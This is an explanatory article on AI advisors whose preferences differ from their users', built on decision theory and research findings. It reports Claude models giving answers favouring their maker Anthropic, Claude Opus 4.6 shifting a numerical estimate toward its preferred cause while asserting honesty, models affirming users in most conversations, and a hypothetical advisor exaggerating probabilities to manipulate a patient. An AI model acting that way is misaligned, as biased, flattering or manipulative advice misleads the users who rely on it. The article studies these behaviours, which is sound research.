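# When an AI Advisor's Preferences Differ from Those of the Person It Advises

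## What does it mean for an AI advisor's preferences to differ from its user's?

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an option or supplies information to a person who makes the decision. Most current advisors are large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. People consult them about money, health, work and family. An advisor that has its facts right and reasons well may still recommend something the person would not want, because its recommendations follow a ranking of the possible outcomes that differs from the person's own.

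People had advisors whose preferences differed from their own long before AI. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a financial advisor who charges fees the client would rather not pay and a doctor who spends less time on a case than the patient would like. The client and the patient may still do better with the expert than without.

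### The parts of an advice problem

A woman with $10,000 in savings asks an AI where to keep the money for a year. She is the user, the AI is the advisor, and her options are a stock fund and a savings account. The best choice depends on the state, a fact about the world that she does not fully know. Here, the state is whether the stock market will rise or fall. Each option leads, in each state, to an outcome, which is a sum of money at the end of the year. A belief is the probability someone assigns to a state or an outcome. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, and a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent the ranking and how strong it is. The advisor's recommendation is only a message, and the user makes the final choice.

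The standard rule for combining beliefs with utilities is to "choose the act with the highest expected utility" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). Suppose the market has a 0.7 chance of rising, which would turn her $10,000 into $11,500, and a 0.3 chance of falling, which would leave her with $8,500. The savings account would leave her with $10,300 either way. A loss would hurt her badly, so her utilities are 0 for $8,500, 75 for $10,300 and 100 for $11,500. The expected utility of stocks is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. The expected utility of the account is 75, so it is the better choice for her, even though stocks would leave her with more money on average ($10,600).

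Now suppose the advisor accepts the same probabilities, but its recommendations treat $10,300 as worth 60. It will recommend stocks, since 70 is more than 60. The advisor and user rank the three outcomes in the same order and differ only in the value they assign to the safe one. This is still a preference gap, because a preference gap is a difference in how the advisor and user rank outcomes or in how strongly they prefer one outcome to another.

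An advisor that valued the safe outcome at 72 would also differ from her, but it would still recommend the account, which is what she would choose. Agreement on one question is therefore weak evidence that their preferences match. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) goes further, concluding that when an AI may misread the options, all of its recommendations can suit the user even though it ranks the options differently than she does.

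### The saver and her share of stocks

Much of the economic theory of advice replaces the two options with a sliding scale. The saver now chooses what share of her savings to put in stocks, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The best share for her, *w*, depends on her taste for risk and on facts she does not fully know, such as the likely returns on stocks. The advisor knows *w* but would like her to choose *w* + *b*, where *b* is the advisor's bias. If *w* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the advisor favours 0.5.

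Her loss from choosing a share *a* is the squared distance from her best share, (*a* − *w*)². Choosing too much is therefore as bad as choosing too little by the same amount, and large errors are far worse than small ones. If she follows the advice exactly, *a* equals *w* + *b* and she loses *b*², as long as *w* + *b* does not exceed 1. A bias of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, and a bias of 0.3 gives a loss nine times as large, 0.09. These losses are in units of utility, not dollars, so only comparisons between them are meaningful.

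The advisor's loss has the same form, (*a* − *w* − *b*)². The advisor's and user's preferences partly agree. If *w* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, for example, both would much rather the user choose 0.45 than 0.9.

### What "preference" means for a language model

Saying that a language model "would like" something raises the question of whether it can like anything. Economists have had a similar dispute about people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, leading economists in the 1930s still took preferences to be real mental evaluations rather than descriptions fitted to behaviour afterwards. The revealed-preference approach, described in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026), instead infers preferences from choices and identifies when some ranking could account for those choices.

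The behavioural reading is the useful one for an AI advisor. Its preference is the ranking that its recommendations are consistent with. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models AI consultants this way, as systems that training causes to act as though they were maximising some implicit preferences. It adds that a deployed consultant typically has access only to its conversation with the user, and never to what happens to her later. So "the advisor wants *w* + *b*" means that, over many such questions, its recommendations are about *b* above the share that is best for the person asking.

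*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a pattern. In one experiment, a would-be investor asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, with only the AI company they mentioned changing between versions. Claude models gave lower probabilities, and so encouraged the investor more, when the company was their own maker, Anthropic. GPT models showed no such tilt, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against its maker, Google. The paper infers a value from the shift in answers, without assuming that the model pursues that value in other contexts.

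That restraint is wise, because a ranking that shows up in a model's advice need not show up elsewhere. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the stated preferences of five leading models predicted whom they recommended for donations, though nobody had told them to act on those preferences. These preferences had mixed effects on the models' accuracy on a quiz and no detectable effect on complex tasks.

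Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found that models' preferences predicted their choices but did not work as motives. They fitted rankings of outcomes to the choices of seven models, and these rankings predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Blind language-model judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome over the work done for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

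### The objection that models have no preferences at all

Some researchers would not use the word "preferences" for AI models at all. Stephen Casper of MIT, quoted by MIT News, called models "imitators deep down", without a stable and coherent set of beliefs and preferences. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaningful speech requires. These objections need different answers, because the first is about stability and the second is about whether models have the necessary mental states.

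Doubt about whether an AI advisor has a mind does not change the user's problem. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal, such as a room at 70 degrees, whether or not it has a mind. If a landlord has set the thermostat to 66 and the tenant wants 70, the tenant is cold even if the thermostat has no desires. Similarly, the saver who follows her advisor loses *b*² regardless of what is going on inside it.

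The doubt about stability is more serious, because without a stable pattern of preferences there is no *b*. The evidence on stability conflicts. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) found that a utility function describes models' choices better as the models get larger. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026), which had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, also found fewer circular preferences in more capable models.

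*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) set a harder test. It took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote weaker and stronger versions of each. For example, ten minutes of human happiness had seven versions, from a faint flicker to the most intense joy of a life. Models then chose between each version and fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator. A coherent model should never choose the happiness less often as it gets more intense. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed, according to a summary by the researchers' own group, MINT. The test is strict because one small dip fails a whole sequence, and models did better when they reasoned before answering. Still, the result counts against the idea that one fixed ranking governs everything a model writes.

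An advisor's preferences have to be measured from the advice it gives in the kind of conversation where people receive it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5, when asked directly how to divide a £97 lottery prize between a participant and a malaria charity, gave the charity everything in all 20 trials. When the same model advised real people in a live chat and named a sum to donate, that sum averaged about £37. Measuring the model's bias with the direct question would therefore have greatly overstated how much it advises people to donate.

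Instability in the advisor's preferences also adds to the user's expected loss. Suppose the saver's advisor recommends *w* + *b* + *e*, where *e* is a random error that averages zero. Her expected loss is *b*² plus the variance of *e*. If *b* is 0.1 and the error is equally likely to be +0.1 or −0.1, she loses 0.02 on average, twice the loss from the bias alone. If *b* is zero, so that the advisor has no consistent leaning, her expected loss still equals the variance of *e*.

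### Errors that resemble a preference gap

That scatter is one form of lack of skill. An advisor may rank outcomes exactly as the saver does and then miscalculate the compound interest. Poor reasoning can also push advice steadily in one direction, which makes it easy to mistake for a preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) warns that a model may look selfish only because it plans a single step ahead. The paper therefore uses a model's choices in cooperation games to jointly estimate what the model values and how it turns those values into actions, allowing for short planning, habit and lapses. This method predicted new choices better than assuming that the model planned perfectly.

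Wrong facts produce a belief gap, in which the advisor and user differ in the probabilities they assign to outcomes rather than in how they rank them. If the advisor overestimates the return on stocks, it will recommend putting too large a share of savings in them, even though it ranks outcomes just as the saver does. Similarly, if the thermostat's sensor reads four degrees too high, the tenant is as cold as if the target were set four degrees too low, but recalibrating the sensor fixes only the first problem.

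An advisor can also misread the question. Kops and Tsakas imagine a user who asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation in the economics literature and receives one from a political science journal, because the AI defines "economics" more broadly than the user does. In the bubble experiment, some models took the investor to be asking about the named company's own prospects, in which case the name should affect the answer. Betley and colleagues therefore ran another version, in which the company appeared only as a tag on a tweet and the question was whether *any* company would reach human-level AI with language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic, which misreading cannot easily explain.

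The distinction matters to the saver because better arithmetic, correct data or a clearer question will fix the corresponding error but won't remove a preference gap. An advisor with perfect skill and information that fully understood her question would still recommend *w* + *b*.

### Advice and delegation

Delegation means letting the AI make or carry out the choice. If the saver hands her account to the AI, her share of stocks becomes *w* + *b* and the loss of *b*² is certain. With advice, as Immorlica and colleagues stress, the user keeps the power to make or veto every action that affects her. She can ask for reasons, discount the advice or ignore it.

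How much this helps depends on what she knows about the bias. If the advisor recommends 0.5 and she knows that *b* is 0.1, she subtracts it, chooses 0.4 and loses nothing. If she wrongly believes that *b* is 0.3, she chooses 0.2 and loses 0.04, four times what she would lose by following the recommendation. The correction assumes that the advisor keeps recommending *w* + *b*, but an advisor that expected her to subtract the bias could recommend a higher number.

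People don't always follow advice. In the lottery experiment, participants who had talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £30.40 for those who had no advice, but Maier and colleagues could not distinguish this difference from chance. It is also weak evidence of resistance because the model affirmed what the person was doing in 87% of the conversations, which gave people little to resist. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews other findings, which are mixed. People reported following AI advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations, but they seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. A weak argument gives the user a reason to hesitate, but she gets no such warning when an advisor whose preferences differ from hers argues well.

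## Why is sharing someone's beliefs not the same as sharing their preferences?

A patient is deciding whether to have an operation that succeeds with probability *p*. Success is worth 100 to her and failure is worth 0. If she declines, she stays in her present condition, which is worth 80. She believes *p* is 0.7, so the operation's expected utility is 0.7 × 100 = 70. That is less than 80, so she declines.

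The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains where a number like 80 comes from. The worst outcome is set at 0 and the best at 100, and the value of the middle outcome depends on which gamble between those two the person finds exactly as good. For this patient, that gamble has an 80% chance of success, so she would accept the operation only if *p* were above 0.8. The number describes a trade-off, not an amount of happiness. Similarly, saying that an advisor values her present condition at 60 means that it recommends the operation whenever it puts the chance of success above 0.6.

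### Three advisors and one trial

The patient consults three advisors.

| | Believed chance of success | Value of present condition | Expected utility of operation | Choice or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.7 | 80 | 70 | Decline |
| Advisor A | 0.7 | 60 | 70 | Operate |
| Advisor B | 0.9 | 80 | 90 | Operate |
| Advisor C | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | Decline |

Advisors A and B both recommend the operation, but A differs from the patient only in its preferences and B only in its beliefs. If she shows them a large trial in which the operation succeeded for 70% of patients like her, B lowers its estimate of success to 70% and changes its advice to "decline". A's estimate was already 70%, so it still recommends the operation.

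A different trial result could have ended the patient's disagreement with A even though their preferences would still have differed. If 90% of the operations had succeeded, the operation's expected utility for her would have risen to 90 and she would have chosen it, as A advised. She and A disagree about what to do only when the chance of success is between 0.6 and 0.8.

Advisor C tells her to decline, which is what she wants to do anyway, but only because two differences between them cancel out. C is more pessimistic than she is about the operation, and it also values her present condition less. If she shows C the trial, it raises its estimate to 0.7, values the operation at 70 and her present condition at 60, and recommends the operation. Correcting C's factual mistake therefore makes its advice worse for her, because following it would give her something she values at 70 instead of 80.

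Mongin (2015) named this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. He imagines a poor country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, while others love the old way of life and expect the bridge not to affect it. In a starker case from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, two men both prefer a duel to no duel because each is at least 85% sure that he will win. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, a 2025 paper on group choice, calls such agreement "a merely superficial consensus".

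Mongin wrote about whether a government should act on unanimous preferences, but his reasoning also applies to second opinions. C's agreement should give the patient little reassurance, since C's reasons contradict hers. Such cases are not oddities. Mongin shows that if two rational people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they will agree for conflicting reasons.

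### Separating probability from utility

The table gives beliefs and values a column each. The standard justification comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 started from a person's preferences among options, which he called acts. Savage proved that if these preferences obey certain axioms, the person chooses as if she were maximising

Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(outcome of the act in state *s*),

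where *p* is a probability for each state and *u* is a utility for each outcome. As Mongin notes, the axioms leave only one possible *p*, and they fix *u* apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit.

One of the axioms helps separate beliefs from preferences by requiring that the event a person would rather bet on not depend on the size of the prize. If the patient would rather bet on the operation succeeding than on a coin landing heads when the prize is £10, she should also do so when the prize is £1,000. Her choice between the bets then shows which event she thinks is more likely, however much she values money.

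Separating beliefs from preferences also requires each outcome to have the same value in every state. This condition can easily fail in medicine, where £1,000 may be worth less to a patient whose operation has failed. This is one reason why choices alone may not show whether two people differ in their preferences or their beliefs. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) choose not to impose the condition. They instead have a machine learn a single score for each act from a person's choices, which they describe as the common setting in machine learning. A system trained this way could predict that the patient will decline surgery without distinguishing pessimism about the operation from contentment with her present life.

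### What counts as a mistake

Savage derived both probabilities and utilities for each person separately, but economists let people in their models have any tastes while usually assuming that everyone would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann explained this difference by saying that tastes are "inherently personal". It makes sense to speak of an unbiased estimate of a probability, but not of an unbiased taste. People criticise each other for wishful thinking, which means letting preferences influence beliefs. People can also sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, but not what their own tastes should be.

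*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) illustrates the difference with two mathematically identical trades. Alice likes apples twice as much as bananas, Bob likes bananas twice as much as apples, and they swap fruit. Ann thinks there is a 2/3 chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is 1/3, and they bet a dollar each on it. All four people expect to benefit. The fruit swap does leave Alice and Bob better off, because neither can be wrong about which fruit they prefer, but Ann's and Bill's probabilities cannot both be correct.

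This argument does not require a true probability that someone could look up. Gilboa and colleagues know of no objective way to measure the chance that oil will pass $100, but they argue that people can meaningfully debate such a number and try to persuade each other with evidence.

Outcomes over many cases also provide a check. An advisor is calibrated if things it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. One failed operation can't refute B's 0.9, but thirty failures in a hundred such operations would be strong evidence against it. Accuracy requires more than calibration, since an advisor that gave every patient a 0.7 chance of success could be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell good candidates for surgery from bad ones.

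A common way to score individual forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If 70% of operations succeed, B's forecast of 0.9 has an average score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. C's 0.5 also averages 0.25, while A's 0.7 averages 0.21. A has the best average score of the three, but it recommends an operation that the patient doesn't want.

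No such record could test A's valuation of 60, because that number can only be judged against the patient's own preferences. Her preferences could still be criticised for being inconsistent. For example, if she preferred surgery to waiting, waiting to medication, and medication to surgery, she could pay for a series of swaps and end up where she began. But someone could consistently hold a value of either 60 or 80.

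### Why evidence brings beliefs together

When two people disagree about a fact, each can learn something from the disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives an example with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every possible bias equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one sees heads while the other sees tails. The one who saw heads now puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

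Aumann's theorem generalises this. A prior is a probability that someone holds before receiving private information, and a posterior is what it becomes afterwards. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, both know that both know them, and so on without end. Without common knowledge, the posteriors may differ. In Aumann's example, each person knows the other's posterior, but one posterior is 1/2 and the other is 1/3, because one person is unsure whether the other knows hers.

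To prove this, let *K* be everything that is common knowledge between the two people. *K* leaves open various things that the first person might have learned in private. Since her posterior *q*₁ is common knowledge, she would have arrived at *q*₁ whichever of these she had learned. The prior probability of the event given *K* is a weighted average of her posteriors across these possibilities, so it is also *q*₁. By the same argument for the second person, it is *q*₂. Both people have the same prior and the same *K*, so *q*₁ equals *q*₂.

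Two people who hear each other's beliefs can both end up with a belief that neither held at first. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones, from which two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. Each is then asked whether the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say "probably not", because the other person probably drew black. If both say this and hear each other, each realises that the other also drew white, so the total is two and both change their answer to yes.

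Aumann's result has no counterpart for preferences. His proof works because both posteriors come from one prior combined with different information. A similar argument could reconcile A's 60 with the patient's 80 only if both numbers came from a shared starting valuation combined with different information, and the gap would then be one of belief. When the patient tells A that her present condition is worth 80 to her, A learns something about her, but this gives A no reason to change its recommendation unless its ranking already gives weight to what she wants.

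People often fall short of the ideal the theorem describes. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions "nevertheless disagree heartily", and suggested that they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies four assumptions that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update it by the standard rule of conditional probability, that they learn only truths, and that whoever knows something knows that she knows it. The paper shows that if any one of these is weakened, people with the same prior can go on disagreeing openly. A patient talking to a language model doesn't know what prior it started from, if it had one, or how it updates, so she can't assume that an honest exchange will end in agreement.

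Agreement can also arise without any evidence. *As Confidence Aligns*, a 2025 experiment on people making decisions with an AI, found that participants' confidence in their own judgements drifted towards the AI's stated confidence. The drift did not depend on how accurate the participants were, and some of it remained when they went back to deciding alone. Immediate feedback on their answers weakened it. So a user may come to share an advisor's belief because they have picked up the confidence with which the advisor stated it.

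### When a better-informed advisor gives worse advice

If an advisor shares the patient's preferences, more information can only help her on average. Suppose a scan sorts patients into two equal groups, whose operations succeed 90% and 50% of the time. Without the scan, the overall chance of success is 70%, and the advisor recommends declining the operation, which is worth 80 to her. With the scan, the advisor recommends the operation only to the first group, and the average value to patients rises to (90 + 80) / 2 = 85.

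Advisor A also benefits from this scan. Without it, A recommends the operation to everyone, which is worth only 70 to her, but with the scan A sorts the patients exactly as the aligned advisor does and reaches 85 too.

But suppose a riskier operation succeeds 55% of the time overall, and a scan divides patients into groups with success rates of 70% and 40%. Without the scan, A compares 55 for the operation with 60 for declining and recommends declining, as the patient would wish. With the scan, A recommends the operation to the 70% group, and the average value to the patient falls from 80 to 75, even though everything A has learned is true. The aligned advisor would have recommended declining in both groups.

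An advisor can also use its knowledge of the patient against her. If A knows that she will accept the operation only when the chance of success is above 0.8, it knows how much it would have to exaggerate to change her mind. An advisor that reported 0.85 for this reason would look just like one that had made B's honest mistake. The Claude models' reassuring answers about their own maker in the "AI bubble" experiment had a similar effect, though the experiment did not show a deliberate strategy. Herrmann and colleagues point out more generally that a highly capable AI has options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation. They also stress that the standard results on when to defer to an expert's beliefs assume shared values.

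### An experiment on aligning confidence

Some research on "alignment" between AI advisors and their users concerns only beliefs. For *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and said how confident they were that it was red. They then saw an AI's probability that it was red and could revise their guess. Players won a point, worth £0.12, for a correct final guess and lost a point for a wrong one.

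The AI was perfectly calibrated by design. It gave the same number, say 60%, for two kinds of pile, one somewhat redder than that and one somewhat less red, so the number was right on average. The experiment varied whether the players' own impressions could help them tell the two kinds apart. One group of about 100 players saw fair samples of the cards. A second group saw samples that exaggerated the real difference, making red piles look redder. A third saw samples biased the opposite way, so the redder pile tended to look less red than it was.

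Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI aligned with a player if red is more likely when both the AI and the player are more confident of red. They measure misalignment as the largest amount by which red came up more often when both were less confident than when both were more confident. Misalignment was 0.06 with fair samples, 0.10 with exaggerated ones and 0.20 with misleading ones.

Alignment in this sense made the AI more helpful. When their first guess was not the best one available, players in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than players in the misled group. The AI was equally well calibrated for all three groups, so calibration alone does not make an advisor's numbers easy to use.

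Realigning the AI itself had a much smaller effect. A fourth group saw the same misleading samples, but the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities to account for how confident the player was, using data from the games of 302 other participants. The adjustment cut the misalignment from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved players' final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. This smaller gain is more relevant to someone designing an advisor, who can adjust the AI's numbers but not what the user has already seen. The researchers expect a larger gain from a finer adjustment.

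None of this concerns preferences, because every player wanted a correct guess and the AI had no other goal. Suppose a correct guess of red paid one player twice as much as a correct guess of black. She should then guess red whenever its chance is above 1/3. An AI that put the chance at 40% and recommended black would give her bad advice, however well its confidence matched the cards and her own impressions.

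### Preferences that depend on beliefs

The two gaps are harder to tell apart when a preference rests on a belief. The patient may value her present condition at 80 because she expects it to stay as it is. Suppose it actually has an even chance of worsening to a state she would value at 40. Declining the operation is then a gamble worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60, the same number that A used. If A's 60 reflects this prognosis, A and the patient differ only in their beliefs, and once she learns the prognosis she will want the operation too, since 70 is more than 60.

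"Present condition" described the outcome too vaguely. Before concluding that an advisor has different preferences, the user has to describe the outcomes in enough detail to leave no facts in dispute. If A and the patient agree on how her illness will develop and what recovery involves, and A still puts the value at 60, the remaining difference is one of preference.

Many everyday preferences depend on beliefs in this way. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish wanting a goal from wanting a particular action as a means to it, and cite research showing that people often keep the goal but switch means as circumstances change. Someone who wants a certain drug because she thinks it will relieve her pain will usually stop wanting it when she learns that it doesn't. The role of beliefs also qualifies Aumann's remark that nobody can sensibly ask an expert about her own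 tastes. A patient considering an operation can ask what life afterward is like for other people, and the answer may change how she values that outcome, though she still decides how much weight to give it.

Preferences also change for reasons unrelated to evidence. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they read how many patients survive it rather than how many die, although the probabilities were identical. They also review evidence that choosing an option can lead people to value it more. If an advisor's phrasing moved the patient's valuation from 80 to 65, she would accept the operation and the disagreement would end, but she would have learned nothing about her illness. It would then be unclear whether to judge the advice by her earlier or later valuation.

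### Mistaken beliefs about what the user wants

A fourth advisor, D, aims only to serve the patient's preferences. It correctly believes that the operation has a 70% chance of success, but wrongly believes that her present condition is worth 60 to her. D recommends the operation, as A does, and she loses just as much by following its advice. But D has a belief gap, because what she wants is a fact about the world and D is wrong about it. The trial data won't correct this mistake. If the patient said "I'd only do it if the chance were above 80%", D would change its advice and A would not.

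Benavoli and colleagues study advisors like D through "assistance games", in which an AI and a person share one utility function but only the person knows what it is. The AI starts out uncertain and learns from her behaviour, so it has a reason to ask questions. Suppose D thinks the patient is equally likely to value her present condition at 50 or at 80. The average is 65, so if D doesn't ask, it will recommend the operation, which is worth 70. If D asks, it can recommend the operation when the answer is 50 and recommend declining it when the answer is 80, for an average of (70 + 80) / 2 = 75. A gains nothing by asking, because no answer would change the ranking it follows.

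The contrast fades if D is too certain. Benavoli and colleagues describe an earlier result that an AI has less incentive to defer to a person when it is very certain of what she wants and regards her as irrational. A version of D that was certain of 60 would see no point in asking, might attribute her protests to fear of surgery, and would be as hard to correct as A.

D may also be trying to learn a preference that the patient doesn't have. She may be unable to compare the chance of a cure to a settled life with her illness, in which case no single number describes her preferences. Benavoli and colleagues note that the comparisons used to train language models usually force people to pick one of two answers even when they find them incomparable. A person forced to pick this way may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow, and the AI will then treat her as inconsistent when she has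 no preference between them. They propose letting people say that they cannot choose, and building systems that can represent that answer.

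## How can a difference in preferences be detected and measured?

A user sees what an advisor recommends, but not the probabilities and values that would explain it. Advisors A and B both told the patient to have the operation, one because of its values and the other because of its beliefs. Someone who saw only their advice could not tell which was which, so they would not know whether to show an advisor the trial data or find a different one.

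### Why recommendations alone fit many explanations

Collecting more recommendations helps less than one might expect. An option's expected utility depends on probabilities and utilities only through their product in each state. Multiply a state's probability by some factor *k*, divide every utility in that state by the same *k*, and the product does not change:

*p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) = [*k*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)] × [*u*(*a*, *s*) / *k*(*s*)],

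where *a* is the option and *s* the state. Each state can have its own factor, as long as the new probabilities still add up to 1. The new beliefs and utilities then lead to exactly the same choices as the old ones.

Advisor A, with its 0.7 chance of success, values the operation at 70 and declining at 60. Now imagine an advisor E that puts the chance of success at only 0.4. E values a successful operation at 175 and a failed one at 0. It values declining at 105 if the operation would have succeeded and at 30 if it would have failed. For E, the operation is worth 0.4 × 175 = 70 and declining is worth 0.4 × 105 + 0.6 × 30 = 60, the same totals as for A. (The factors are 4/7 for success and 2 for failure.)

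E's utilities are state-dependent, meaning that E values the same outcome differently in different states. This could make sense here because patients whose operations would succeed may be fitter to begin with, and fitter people may also live better without surgery.

Watching the two advisors treat other patients would not distinguish them either, because E's recommendations always match A's. If a scan lowers A's estimate to 0.5, it lowers E's to about 0.22, and both then recommend declining. Savage's condition that an outcome has the same value in every state would rule E out, but the advisors' recommendations cannot confirm that the condition holds.

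The problem gets worse if an advisor's values may depend on the evidence it sees. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that some combination of beliefs and values would then fit any pattern of decisions. An advisor that recommends surgery for patients with good scans might expect the operations to succeed, or might simply like operating on such patients. The paper therefore assumes that values don't depend on the evidence, and treats anything in an advisor's decisions that predicts the outcome as part of its beliefs.

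### Stating the probabilities

The patient can avoid this problem by stating the probability of success and varying it. She asks each advisor what she should do if the operation succeeds for 5% of patients exactly like her, then 10%, and so on, and notes the percentage at which each one's advice changes.

| | Own estimate of success | Choice or advice on that estimate | Stated chance above which it favours the operation |
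|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 0.7 | Decline | 0.8 |
| Advisor A | 0.7 | Operate | 0.6 |
| Advisor B | 0.9 | Operate | 0.8 |
| Advisor E | 0.4 | Operate | 0.3 |

B switches at exactly the same point as the patient, so it differs from her only in its beliefs. A and E gave identical ordinary advice, but now they differ.

The test works only if the advisor accepts the stated chance. Suppose B distrusts the stated chance and averages it with its own estimate of 0.9. B will then switch when the stated chance reaches 0.7, because the average of 0.7 and 0.9 is 0.8. The patient would wrongly conclude that B values her present condition at 70 instead of 80.

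Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reversed this test by stating how bad each kind of error was and inferring the probability. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They used 16 prompts for each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. Several of the decision prompts told the model when to act, in one of three equivalent ways. For example, acting when the probability exceeds one third is the same as treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accepting a bet at 2:1 odds.

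If a model has a belief about a case and follows such instructions, a single number should predict its answers to all 16 prompts. This largely held for the most capable models, where predictions from the inferred number ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Weaker models did much worse, and their answers sometimes reflected the same belief across prompts without following the stated thresholds or odds. The switching test is therefore more trustworthy for a strong advisor than for a weak one, although accepting a stated cost is not quite the same as accepting a stated probability.

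Real users seldom state their values so precisely. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) treats a question that omits them as undecidable, because the evidence may support a probability, but no action follows until someone supplies the missing utility. The paper trains a model to report its probability in such cases and withhold an action. An ordinary advisor that recommends an action anyway is using a utility of its own, and the switching test measures that default.

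### Asking the advisor

Asking an advisor for its probability and then working out its values from its advice would be quicker, but this requires the advice to follow from the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues found a way to check this without knowing the advisor's utilities. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of being ill but recommends treatment for only half of them, and that half turns out to be ill more often than the other. The model's decisions then reflect information that its stated 30% leaves out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies in diagnostic tasks from four areas of medicine, though the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

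A preference can also distort the stated estimate. In one experiment by Betley and colleagues, a user asks how many spots there are on all living giraffes. The user adds that, because of a bet with a friend, money will go to a good cause if the estimate is 40 million or lower and to a bad cause if it is higher. In one run, a summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning started at 54 million, moved down to 48 and then 41 million, and ended at 36 million, with repeated assurances that the estimate was honest. Someone who saw only the final answer could mistake it for an ordinary low estimate.

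The researchers detected the preference by swapping the causes and asking again. The facts about giraffes are the same in both versions, so a consistent difference between the estimates must come from the donation. Anyone testing an advisor can use this design without knowing the correct answer. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may be indifferent between the causes or may have a preference and keep it out of its estimate.

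When asked directly, a model can report the opposite of the preference it acts on. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms on 27 tasks, such as diagnosing heart disease and recommending films. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points out of 100. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, along with the true results, and asked them to bet on one. The expert and the algorithm were each the better predictor in half of the trials, but in the tasks on student performance and reoffending, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time.

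These models were from 2024, and the smaller ones showed the discrepancy more. Stated preferences are sometimes more informative. When Betley and colleagues asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities, many tended to pick the one they had rated higher. But a hiring manager who asked one of the 2024 models whether it favoured human judgement could have got an answer opposite to the preference its advice showed.

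### When the advisor misreads the options

Kops and Tsakas drop the earlier assumption that the advisor and the user agree on what the options are. In their model, a user presents a menu of options, the AI forms its own reading of the menu, and it recommends whatever it ranks highest in that reading. The user sees only the menu and the recommendation. The only restriction on the readings is that they must be monotonic, which means that adding options to a menu never removes anything from the AI's reading of it.

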